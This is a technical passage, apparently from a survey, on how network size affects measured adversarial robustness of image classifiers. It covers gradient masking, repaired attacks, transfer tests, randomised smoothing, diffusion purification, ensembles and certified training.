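Networks trained only on clean images also seem to grow more robust as they get larger. Mądry and colleagues found this with FGSM, and Borji found it with a 20-step PGD attack as well. Part of the trend, and sometimes nearly all of it, comes from attacks working less well on larger networks.

### Why a confident network defeats a gradient attack

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The margin m is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. If the remaining classes are negligible, the loss and its gradient are

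$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \nabla_x L=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla_x\big(z_{\text{other}}-z_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

The last factor is the direction the attacker needs, because it raises the wrong logit and lowers the correct one. The fraction in front changes only the gradient's length, which does not affect PGD's steps, so a large margin would offer no protection with exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The computation for a margin of 20 is as follows.

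1. The term e⁻²⁰ is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹.
2. Softmax divides by 1 + 2.1 × 10⁻⁹. The next number after 1 in single precision is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the sum rounds to 1.
3. The correct class therefore gets a probability of exactly 1, and the loss is log 1 = 0.
4. The gradient with respect to the correct logit is this probability minus 1, which is now zero. The attacker learns nothing about how to lower that logit.
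5. The gradient with respect to the other logit is still about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, so half of the direction survives. At margins above about 104, this number also rounds to zero and the attacker has no gradient at all.

The rounding in steps 2 to 4 occurs at any margin above about 16.6.

A network with large margins is not necessarily robust. Multiplying all the weights and biases in the last layer by 4 raises a margin of 5 to 20 but doesn't change the network's prediction for any image. Its true robust accuracy therefore stays the same, though its measured robust accuracy may rise. Ordinary training also pushes margins up, because larger margins keep lowering the loss. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits this growth.

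In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found this failure in networks not designed to resist attacks. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and attacked it with FGSM at a budget of 8/255. The average margin was 18.7 for images on which the attack failed and 7.2 for those on which it succeeded. The gradient was, on average, about 60 times smaller where the attack failed.

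FGSM perturbations computed on a separately trained network reduced the first network's accuracy to 13.22%, compared with 14.04% under direct FGSM. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so this result is a sign of gradient masking.

### Repairing the attack

The attacker can avoid the rounding by changing the loss without changing the network. One way is to choose a wrong class and take steps that lower the cross-entropy for that class. With a margin of 20, this loss is about 20, and the gradients for the two logits are close to 1 and −1.

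Dividing all the logits by a constant T before computing the loss also works. With T = 10, the margin of 20 becomes 2, the loss is 0.13 and the fraction in the gradient formula is 0.12. If T is too small, the rounding remains. If T is very large, all the probabilities become nearly equal, and the attack pushes towards every wrong class instead of the closest one.

The ratio loss that Croce and Hein built into AutoAttack needs no such constant. For logits of 30, 10 and 5, the ratio is (30 − 10)/(30 − 5), or 0.8, and multiplying every logit by 4 leaves it at 0.8.

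Lee and Chandrakasan compared the first two repairs on their network.

| Loss used by the attack | Accuracy under FGSM, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ2, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 14.04% | 3.82% |
| Logits divided by 10 | 3.51% | 0.11% |
| Logits divided by 100 | 4.51% | 0.28% |
| Target: random class | 4.20% | 0.25% |
| Target: least likely class | 6.52% | 1.39% |
| Target: second most likely class | 3.08% | 0.03% |

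Every repair helps, and aiming at the second most likely class works best here.

They describe two further reasons why attacks fail. A ReLU unit with a negative input outputs zero and passes no gradient, but a perturbation can push its input above zero and activate it. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, has a similar problem because a perturbation can change which value is largest. One FGSM attack at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units and changed 20.6% of the max-pooling choices. The fix uses smooth versions of both operations when computing the gradient.

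Some networks also need more attack steps than usual. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WRN-28 with increasingly strong weight decay, and it kept 7.11% accuracy under 5-step PGD, compared with 0.12% for the same network without weight decay. After 100 steps, the accuracy of the network with weight decay was below 0.1% too. Starting the attack at a point where the gradient changes quickly lowered accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82% with the same amount of computation.

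### Width and pruning under a repaired attack

To test the effect of capacity, Lee and Chandrakasan trained their small network at several widths, all on clean images and with the same weight decay. The narrowest network, width 1, has four convolutional layers with 8, 8, 16 and 16 filters. Width 16 has sixteen times as many filters in each layer. Based on the layer sizes, width 1 has about 137,000 parameters and width 16 has about 34.6 million.

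Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the widest network was 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest. An attack with fixes for zero loss, ReLU and max pooling reduced the difference to 0.41 points using the same number of gradient computations. The other 9.73 points came from standard PGD missing adversarial examples on the wider network. The discrepancy was smaller for the other attacks tested.

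A separate test measured how much robust accuracy falls when PGD aims at the second most likely class instead of using the standard loss.

| Budget | Width 4, weight decay | Width 4, no weight decay | Width 16, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.19 points | 0.87 points | 4.51 points |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0.15 points | 0.24 points | 1.20 points |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.57 points | 2.84 points | 15.29 points |
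| ℓ2, 1.0 | 2.14 points | 3.79 points | 19.62 points |

Without weight decay, the correction is about five times as large at width 16 as at width 4. Lee and Chandrakasan have no theoretical explanation for why wider networks depend more on zero loss. The corrections at 8/255 are small because standard PGD already fools these networks on nearly every image.

The pattern varies with the dataset. On SVHN, accuracy under the standard attacks differed by only about 6 points between narrow and wide networks, versus about 25 on CIFAR-10. Some wide SVHN networks scored lower than narrow ones, and in those cases repairing the attack could increase the difference. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, VGG networks behaved like those on CIFAR-10, but a WRN-50 showed little difference between widths. Readers therefore can't correct an old result by subtracting a fixed amount.

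Pruning gave the clearest example of a wrong conclusion. Lee and Chandrakasan started with a WRN-28-10 and repeatedly removed a quarter of the remaining convolutional weights, training the network a little further each time. After nine rounds, 7.5% of the original convolutional weights were left. They measured robust accuracy with an ℓ2 PGD attack.

| Training and fine-tuning | Change under standard PGD | Change under repaired PGD |
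|---|---|---|
| Without weight decay | loss of more than 25 points | loss of less than 1 point |
| With weight decay | gain of 3.5 points | gain of less than 0.4 points |

Pruning itself had almost no effect on robustness in either experiment, but someone using only the standard attack would conclude that it destroys robustness in the experiment without weight decay and improves it in the one with weight decay. Without weight decay, the original network scored high mainly because its loss was zero, and pruning removed that protection. With weight decay, the extra rounds of training made the pruned network slower to attack.

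### The Carlini-Wagner attack

An earlier paper, *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (Sun, Zhu and Lin, 2019), found a similar discrepancy between attacks. It varied the width of a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, trained on clean images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, and measured the share of correctly classified images that survived each attack. A larger share survived FGSM and PGD in wider networks on all three datasets, but this advantage disappeared under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The loss gradients also shrank as width increased.

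Sun and colleagues leave open why the Carlini-Wagner attack behaves differently. The loss it uses is a likely reason. The attack searches for a short perturbation while minimising

$$\max\Big(z_{\text{correct}}-\max_{i\neq\text{correct}}z_i,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where κ sets how confidently the network must make the mistake. This expression uses the logits directly, so its gradient does not fade as the margin grows. Lee and Chandrakasan ran the attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks, and it succeeded on every image. When they replaced this expression with one based on cross-entropy, the success rate fell to 93.4% for the network trained with weight decay and 88.6% for the one without. The images that survived had zero loss.

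The result of Sun and colleagues has another possible explanation. In its usual form, the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and keeps searching until it finds a perturbation that works. If it succeeds on almost every image at every width, the survival rate cannot show any benefit of width, even if wider networks need larger perturbations. The average length of the successful perturbations would be a better measure.

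Borji's evidence for the universal law of robustness may also come partly from failed attacks, but his results cannot show how much.

### Adversarially trained networks are less affected

None of the networks in these width and pruning experiments were adversarially trained, so the results do not contradict the view that capacity helps networks trained against an attack. Adversarial training probably prevents most zero-loss failures by itself, because the training attack keeps finding perturbations that raise the loss.

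Lee and Chandrakasan tested this on a WRN-28-2. After adversarial training, it had 46.89% robust accuracy under standard PGD at 8/255 and 45.80% under the repaired attack. At 4/255, the repaired attack lowered the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN by 0.8 to 1.5 points. By contrast, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-2 with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, fell from 7.50% to 2.25%.

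This check covered only one width for each architecture, so it does not rule out a larger error on wider adversarially trained networks. Measuring a difference of a point or two between such networks still requires a strong attack.

Even the repaired attack can miss adversarial examples. For one small MNIST network trained to be provably robust, Lee and Chandrakasan computed an exact robust accuracy of 52.40% at a budget of 0.4. Standard PGD gave 54.96% and the repaired version 54.09%.

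### Transfer between networks of different sizes

A transfer attack computes perturbations on one network, the source, and applies them to another, the target. It needs no gradients from the target, so it can expose gradient masking. It also models an attacker who has no access to the target's weights.

Lee and Chandrakasan transferred PGD perturbations between different-width versions of their small CIFAR-10 network. The table shows the target's accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

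| Source width | Target width 1 | Target width 2 | Target width 4 | Target width 8 | Target width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 51.80% | 61.55% | 64.33% | 62.82% |
| 2 | 40.12% | – | 48.55% | 50.23% | 50.49% |
| 4 | 39.83% | 37.23% | – | 38.59% | 39.29% |
| 8 | 38.15% | 33.24% | 32.62% | – | 28.70% |
| 16 | 32.33% | 30.89% | 30.08% | 25.60% | – |

Perturbations from wider sources do more damage to every target. The effect of the target's width depends on the source. Against the narrowest source, wide targets are more robust than the target of width 2. Against a source of width 16, accuracy falls as the target gets wider, perhaps because two wide networks are more similar.

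The choice of source alone can therefore change a target's score by more than 30 points. A large defended network tested only with perturbations from a small source would look much more robust than it is. Repairing the attack on the source lowered every number in the table by another 3 to 6 points, so gradient masking in the source can make a transfer test too easy.

Mądry and colleagues report that as capacity increases, transferred attacks become less effective and the gradients of the source and target networks become less correlated. The first row of the table mostly agrees, but the results for pairs of wide networks do not. The two studies used different networks and training, which may explain the disagreement.

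In a transfer attack, how the source network was trained can matter more than its size. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 7-step PGD perturbations from two other networks of the same architecture. Perturbations from the network trained only on clean images lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, to 86.0%, whereas those from the adversarially trained network lowered it to 64.2%. A transfer attack from an undefended source is therefore a poor test of an adversarially trained network, even when the two have the same capacity.

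### A defence based on reinforcement learning

A defence from June 2026 shows how much gradient masking and the choice of network can affect a reported gain. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train image classifiers by trial and reward. For each image, the network draws a class at random, using its own predicted probabilities half the time and equal probabilities for all classes the other half. The reward is 1 for a correct draw and 0 for a wrong one. After a correct draw, the update makes that class more probable.

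Under the method's formula, each image contributes either its usual cross-entropy gradient or no gradient. On CIFAR-10, the chance that an image contributes its gradient is between 5% and 55%, depending on the probability the network already assigns to the correct class. The method is therefore close to ordinary training that skips images at random. It also runs for 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for the undefended baseline. The comparison does not include a baseline trained on clean images for 2,000 epochs, which would show whether the rewards matter at all.

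The attack is PGD with 250 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 7.0, on pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives accuracy under this attack with ordinary training, accuracy with reinforcement learning, and the defence gain.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer | 5.90% → 36.66% (+30.8) | 3.80% → 15.06% (+11.3) | 2.80% → 10.20% (+7.4) |
| 6-layer | 5.00% → 55.77% (+50.8) | 2.53% → 13.06% (+10.5) | 5.72% → 18.04% (+12.3) |
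| ResNet-18 | 46.08% → 75.44% (+29.4) | 14.83% → 32.15% (+17.3) | 45.00% → 49.02% (+4.0) |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 67.61% → 65.07% (−2.5) | 30.65% → 45.91% (+15.3) | – |

The headline result is the rise from 5% to 56% on the 6-layer network, with a loss of only 2.2 points of clean accuracy. Across networks on CIFAR-10, the change ranges from −2.5 to +50.8 points. The small 4-layer network also had trouble learning CIFAR-100 with reinforcement learning, reaching only 28.38% clean accuracy, compared with 52.40% after ordinary training. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, since random rewards give a noisy training signal.

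The high scores under attack cannot be right. A budget of 7.0 is fourteen times the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes each by at most 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most

$$\tfrac{16}{255}\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 3.48$$

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 could use any ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 16/255. Zou and colleagues measured the 6-layer network's accuracy as 65.52% under ℓ2 PGD at 3.5, but only 4.18% under ℓ∞ PGD at 16/255. Its true robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 is therefore at most 4.18%, and it cannot be higher at 7.0, where the paper reports 55.77%.

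The undefended ResNet-18's 46% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 7.0 is also suspect. On RobustBench, the undefended WRN-28-10 scores 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where every perturbation has an ℓ2 length below 1.8. Zou and colleagues attribute the ResNet-18's score to the smoother representations of deep residual networks, but a failed attack is more plausible. If so, the defence appears to gain less on the ResNet-18 partly because the failed attack already inflates the baseline's score.

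Transfer attacks confirm that the adversarial examples exist. Perturbations computed on the ordinary 6-layer network lowered the accuracy of the 6-layer reinforcement-learning network to 8.29%, and those from an ordinary 4-layer network lowered it to 13.44%. Perturbations from the ordinary 6-layer network left the 4-layer reinforcement-learning network with 32.23% accuracy. In these transfers between depths, the smaller source worked better, unlike in the experiments with width, so it is not safe to assume that a larger source always gives a stronger test.

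Zou and colleagues recognise that their method hides adversarial examples without removing them. They measured the gradients during the attack and found them about six times shorter than in the ordinary network. Successive gradients also pointed in slightly opposite directions, so each PGD step tended to undo part of the previous one. Very large margins could produce some of the same effects, and measuring the margins would show whether zero loss contributes to them.

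Under the first attack in AutoAttack, the gain on the 6-layer CIFAR-10 network shrinks to 1.3 points (16.71% against 15.42%). Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, the gain is 0.4 points. The paper gives the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without stating the norm. Since the undefended network scores higher here than under ℓ2 PGD, the budget was probably 7/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gives a more credible result. On CIFAR-10, the combination scores 32.41% under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the difference is only 1.2 points, and under the first attack in AutoAttack the combination is 1.1 points worse. Both versions trained against a weak one-step attack with a budget of 3/255, so the CIFAR-10 gain may not hold against a stronger adversarially trained baseline.

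### Noise, occlusion and corruption

In some robustness tests, the experimenter adds random noise, covers part of each image, or applies a corruption such as blur or fog, with no attacker involved. Larger networks tend to do better on these tests, partly because they start with higher clean accuracy. The results help judge how a classifier will cope with a poor camera or bad weather, but they do not show how it will do against someone searching for its mistakes.

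In a linear model with n inputs and weights of equal size, an attack can change each input by ε so that all n changes shift the output in the same direction. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift in the output is √n times smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so random noise would have to be about 55 times as large to shift the output as much.

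With occlusion, the difference comes from who chooses the position of the covered patch. A 7×7 patch fits into an MNIST image in 484 positions. Suppose a small network misclassifies every image at 24 of those positions and a large network at 5. With random positions, the small network scores about 95% and the large one about 99%, but an attacker who can choose the position fools both on every image.

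## Defences built around a separate classifier

Randomised smoothing changes how a classifier makes its prediction, turning its accuracy under random noise into a guarantee against adversarial perturbations. Like purification and ensembles, it is built around one or more base classifiers. Researchers can easily swap the base classifier in such a defence, so they can test the defence with classifiers of several sizes. They can also easily mistake gains from a better classifier for gains from the defence.

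### Randomised smoothing

The standard guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For an image x, the smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier f predicts most often for copies of x with added Gaussian noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R can change the prediction of g, where

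$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.64, because 95% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

The formula follows from a worst case. Moving the image by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ. With two classes, the share of copies in class A falls most when the base classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. The share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until the length of δ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This length equals R because p_B is 1 − p_A when there are two classes.

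The base classifier affects the radius only through p_A and p_B. The table assumes that σ = 0.5 and that all the remaining copies go to the runner-up.

| Noisy copies in the top class | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.42 |
| 95% | 0.82 |
| 99% | 1.16 |

Suppose a small base classifier correctly classifies 80% of the noisy copies of an image and a larger one correctly classifies 95%. The defence is the same in both cases, but at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 the image counts towards certified accuracy only with the larger classifier.

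Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Compute a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, set p_B to 1 − p_A and report R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise, abstain.

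Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

This procedure uses no gradients and assumes nothing about the architecture. A large base classifier therefore cannot gain certified accuracy through gradient masking, and extra capacity helps only if the network gets better at classifying noisy images. Certification is slow, taking 15 seconds per image with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images, so their best-known result, 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, has a standard error of about 2 points.

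### One comparison at two sizes

The strongest earlier method that Cohen and colleagues tested came from Wong and colleagues (2018), who train a network together with a provable bound on its outputs. The largest network they had released was a small residual network. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with it twice:

| Base classifier for smoothing | Certified accuracy compared with Wong and colleagues |
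|---|---|
| The same small residual network | Higher at all but the smallest radii |
| A 110-layer residual network | Higher at all radii |

The first row isolates the effect of the defence, and the second adds the effect of capacity. Smoothing does better over most of the range of radii even without a larger network, and only its lead at the smallest radii depends on network size. Cohen and colleagues published these results as curves without numerical values, so readers cannot tell how many points of the advantage come from the defence and how many from capacity. An appendix describes the base classifier in this comparison as a 20-layer network, so the exact sizes are unclear.

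Networks with the same architecture can differ in usable capacity. Wong and colleagues report that their training often regularises a network so heavily that many of its filters and weights become exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues attribute smoothing's lead in the matched test to the base classifier being free to use all of its filters and weights. This part of the lead is due to the defence, because the older training method causes the loss of capacity.

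Two further comparisons, with other certified methods, used networks of different sizes. Cohen and colleagues say their base classifier was the larger one in both, but on SVHN it may have been larger only in depth. They compared a 20-layer residual network with a WRN-16-4. A 20-layer residual network of standard width has about 0.27 million parameters, compared with about 2.7 million for the WRN-16-4. If they used that width, smoothing performed better on SVHN with about a tenth of the parameters.

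### A denoiser in front of a large classifier

A classifier trained only on clean images often fails on noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by removing the noise first. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, with a large pretrained classifier. For the purposes of the guarantee, the two together form the base classifier:

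$$f(x+\eta)=\text{classifier}\big(\text{denoiser}(x+\eta)\big)$$

The radius formula still holds because it applies to any f. But f now contains two large networks, so comparing it with a smoothed ResNet-50 mixes the effects of the denoiser, the classifier and their pretraining data. Fine-tuning the same large classifier on noisy images would give a baseline for measuring what the denoiser adds. Putting the same denoiser in front of a smaller classifier would show the effect of the classifier's size.

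A large network can also improve the clean accuracy of a certified system without adding any certified robustness. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, combine a smoothed ResNet-50 with an ordinary "core" network that has no certificate. If the smoothed network is confident about an image, the system uses its prediction. Otherwise the core network decides. These are their ImageNet results with an EfficientNet-B7, a much more accurate network than the ResNet-50, as the core:

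| Share of images the smoothed network decides | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| 45% | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 78% | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| All | 57.2% | 42.2% |

The combination has 15.8 points higher clean accuracy than a single smoothed ResNet-50 with the same average certified radius. Some of that gain comes from using an EfficientNet-B7 as the core, since a second ResNet-50 in that role also beats the single network, but by less. The core runs only once per image, while certification runs the smoothed network many thousands of times, so a larger core adds almost nothing to the total computation.

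### Purification across classifier sizes

Purification also cleans an image before classifying it, but gives no certificate of robustness. A diffusion purifier adds enough noise to mask a possible perturbation, removes the noise with a generative model, and passes the result to a classifier.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) tested diffusion purification with two classifiers on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its robust accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier defences that used the same architecture and no extra data, by 5.44 points with a WRN-28-10 and 4.69 points with a WRN-70-16. The size of the classifier therefore explains little of the reported gain, and the attack used in the evaluation was a bigger problem.

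Purifiers are hard to attack because their noise changes on every run and the gradient has to pass through many denoising steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, examined how researchers were testing these defences and proposed a more reliable procedure. They also proposed a purifier of their own, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists its results with both classifiers:

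| Classifier behind the purifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 90.16% | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| WRN-70-16 | 90.43% | 66.06% | 56.88% |

AutoAttack usually gives a lower robust accuracy than PGD, but here its scores are 9 to 15 points higher, a sign that it is missing adversarial examples. With a classifier that has seven times as many parameters, robust accuracy falls by 4.4 points under AutoAttack but rises by 1.1 points under PGD. The PGD scores are the tighter upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the larger classifier seems to add about a point at most.

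Adversarial training with generated images is a demanding baseline because it also relies on a generative model, but uses it during training. At the same budget, Lee and Kim's purifier is 7.6 points behind the WRN-28-10 from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* and 9.2 points behind its WRN-70-16. Under AutoAttack alone, the purifier would have appeared to lead by 7.1 points on the smaller classifier and to tie on the larger one.

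A stronger attack can even reverse the order of the classifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested a purifier on CIFAR-10 at half the usual budget, 4/255:

| Classifier behind the purifier | Earlier attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 76.56% | 63.28% |
| WRN-70-16 | 75.78% | 67.19% |

Under the stronger attack, the larger classifier goes from 0.8 points behind the smaller one to 3.9 points ahead. However, all four scores are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a very small test set. With 128 images, each score would have a standard error of about 4 points, so neither ranking is reliable. The drop of 9 to 13 points from the weaker attack to the stronger one is much clearer.

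*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested the widest range of classifiers. It fine-tuned two purifiers with guidance from a WRN-28-10, then placed each in front of five classifiers. The table gives robust accuracy in the harder of the paper's two tests. DDPM and DDIM are two ways of running a diffusion model, and DDIM needs fewer steps.

| Classifier | DDPM purifier | DDIM purifier |
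|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 46.09% | 35.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.14% | 38.77% |
| WRN-28-10 | 51.46% | 47.85% |
| WRN-70-16 | 52.54% | 47.66% |
| ViT-B (a transformer) | 48.63% | 41.02% |

The larger WRN-70-16 does about as well as the WRN-28-10. Architecture matters more than size, since changing only the classifier moves the score by up to 12.8 points with the DDIM purifier. ViT-B has more than twice as many parameters as the WRN-28-10 but scores lower with both purifiers. Fine-tuning with a WRN-28-10 may have favoured both WRN classifiers.

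Differences of this size matter for newer purifiers. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports gains of 1.86 points under PGD and 2.68 under AutoAttack with a WRN-28-10. A change of classifier could easily produce or hide gains that small. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) tests its purifier on CIFAR-10 with the same two wide residual networks, using a 200-step PGD attack that averages the gradient over random runs. Testing both sizes under such an attack lets readers check whether a gain depends on the classifier.

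### Ensembles and total size

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, usually by averaging their probabilities. An attacker has to mislead the combination, which is harder if the members make different mistakes. But an ensemble of k networks also has k times the parameters of one member. Parameter count grows with the square of width, so a single network of the same depth and total size would be about √k times as wide as each member. For eight networks, the size-matched baseline is about 2.8 times as wide as each member.

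The theory does not settle whether an ensemble would beat a single network of the same total size. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, prove that, under certain conditions, two networks together make fewer errors than one on pairs of similar images from different classes. Their theorem draws all the networks from the same family, so it compares a pair with a single member of that family, not with a network twice the size.

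Their experiments compare a larger network with an ensemble of eight ResNet-20s. The ensemble was trained with iGAT, which gives each new adversarial example to a member likely to classify it well. The attack was PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Listed size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | 43M | 81.23% | 38.33% |
| Eight ResNet-20s with iGAT | 9M | 84.95% | 46.25% |

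The "M" probably stands for megabytes, since a ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters and each takes four bytes. The ensemble would then have about 2.2 million parameters, a fifth as many as the single network, so a larger parameter count could not explain its lead of 7.9 points.

The ensemble's gain could come from a weak baseline. Ye and colleagues' baseline for GRAPE, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, scored 51.70% under 20-step PGD. That is 13.4 points higher than the baseline here and 5.5 points higher than the ensemble. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble scores 40.36%, while Pan and Yao's plain ResNet-18 scored 44.33%.

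Single networks closer to the ensemble's size also do well. Huang and colleagues' network with 1.07 million parameters scored 4.7 points higher than the ensemble under 20-step PGD, but its clean accuracy was 4.3 points lower. For their network with 4.27 million parameters, the differences were 7.8 and 0.6 points. Training differed between these studies, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that eight small networks are more robust than one larger network.

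The evidence for iGAT itself is better because it comes from comparing the same eight ResNet-20s with and without the method. The improvements of up to 17% claimed in the abstract are relative. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain under PGD is from 39.63% to 46.27%, or 6.6 points. Under AutoAttack, the same ensemble gains 4.8 points, and the other three ensembles gain between 0.1 and 1.8.

The rule for combining an ensemble's predictions can also change its robustness results, even though it adds no parameters. CLDL, one of these ensembles, scores 45.32% under PGD and 37.04% under AutoAttack when its members' predictions are averaged. When Deng and Mu instead took the highest probability that any member gave each class, it scored 39.34% and 15.30%. The drop was about 22 points under AutoAttack but only about 6 under PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have missed most of it.

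### Certified training and the cost of depth

Certified training makes a network robust in a way that a verifier can prove afterwards. Unlike smoothing, it needs bounds on what happens inside the network. The simplest are the intervals of interval bound propagation (IBP). Suppose each input can vary by at most ε around x₀. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out, the outputs of a layer with weights W then lie in a box with

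$$\text{centre}=Wx_0,\qquad \text{half-width}=|W|\,\varepsilon$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry, and the formula omits biases. The method applies ReLU to both ends of each interval and repeats the calculation for the next layer. If the correct class's score still exceeds every other score in the worst case, the image is certified.

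The boxes are too large because they ignore how units depend on each other. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, which lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) describes the wrapping effect, in which these overestimates accumulate from layer to layer.

Depth makes this worse much faster than width does. Consider a fully connected network with n inputs, n units per layer and the usual random starting weights for ReLU networks. The absolute weights entering each unit add up to about 1.13√n, so each layer multiplies the half-width by about that much. Ignoring ReLU, which can only narrow the intervals, the total growth is:

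| Units per layer | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,400 times | about 16,000 times |
| 200 | about 4,100 times | about 65,000 times |

Doubling the width of the three-layer network quadruples the number of weights and makes the intervals 2.8 times as wide. Adding a fourth layer increases the number of weights by only a third but makes the intervals 11 times as wide. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) uses toy networks with the same problem. Their bounds grow exponentially with depth.

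Training against these bounds pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals small, which uses up some of its capacity. A deeper network needs stronger restrictions to offset the extra growth in the intervals. Widening the network requires a smaller correction per layer and adds units, so it is likely to be the safer way to enlarge it.

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, measures this restriction by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the IBP bounds, computed on a locally linear approximation of the network. A value near 1 means IBP is almost exact and training has regularised the network strongly. At small budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, models with lower tightness had higher certified accuracy, and the most accurate had tightness close to 0. At larger budgets, the relationship was less clear, and reducing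 regularisation carelessly could lower certified accuracy.

A network with such loose IBP bounds needs a more precise verifier, which is the second reason certified networks have stayed small. If the interval entering a ReLU includes zero, the verifier cannot determine whether the unit is on or off. Thirty undecided units have about a billion on/off combinations. Width and depth both add units, but depth also widens the intervals reaching later layers, which leaves more of their units undecided.

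Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* that the worst-case running time of exact verifiers grows exponentially with network size. Faster verifiers solve an easier problem instead, but may fail to certify a robust image. Maleki and colleagues propose a set of verifiers between the fastest relaxations and the slow, precise ones. They also save time by using the slower verifier only for the wrong classes that a faster one cannot rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network, this reduced average verification time by up to 86.3% with no loss of certified accuracy. They tested only fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

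The choice of verifier can bias a comparison between network sizes in the opposite direction to a weak attack. A verifier that fails more often on a large network makes that network look less robust than it is, because every uncertified image counts against it. Also measuring accuracy under a strong attack puts an upper limit on this error. If a network has 40% certified accuracy and 45% accuracy under attack, a better verifier could add at most 5 points to the certified accuracy.

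## Why MNIST and CIFAR-10 give different answers about capacity

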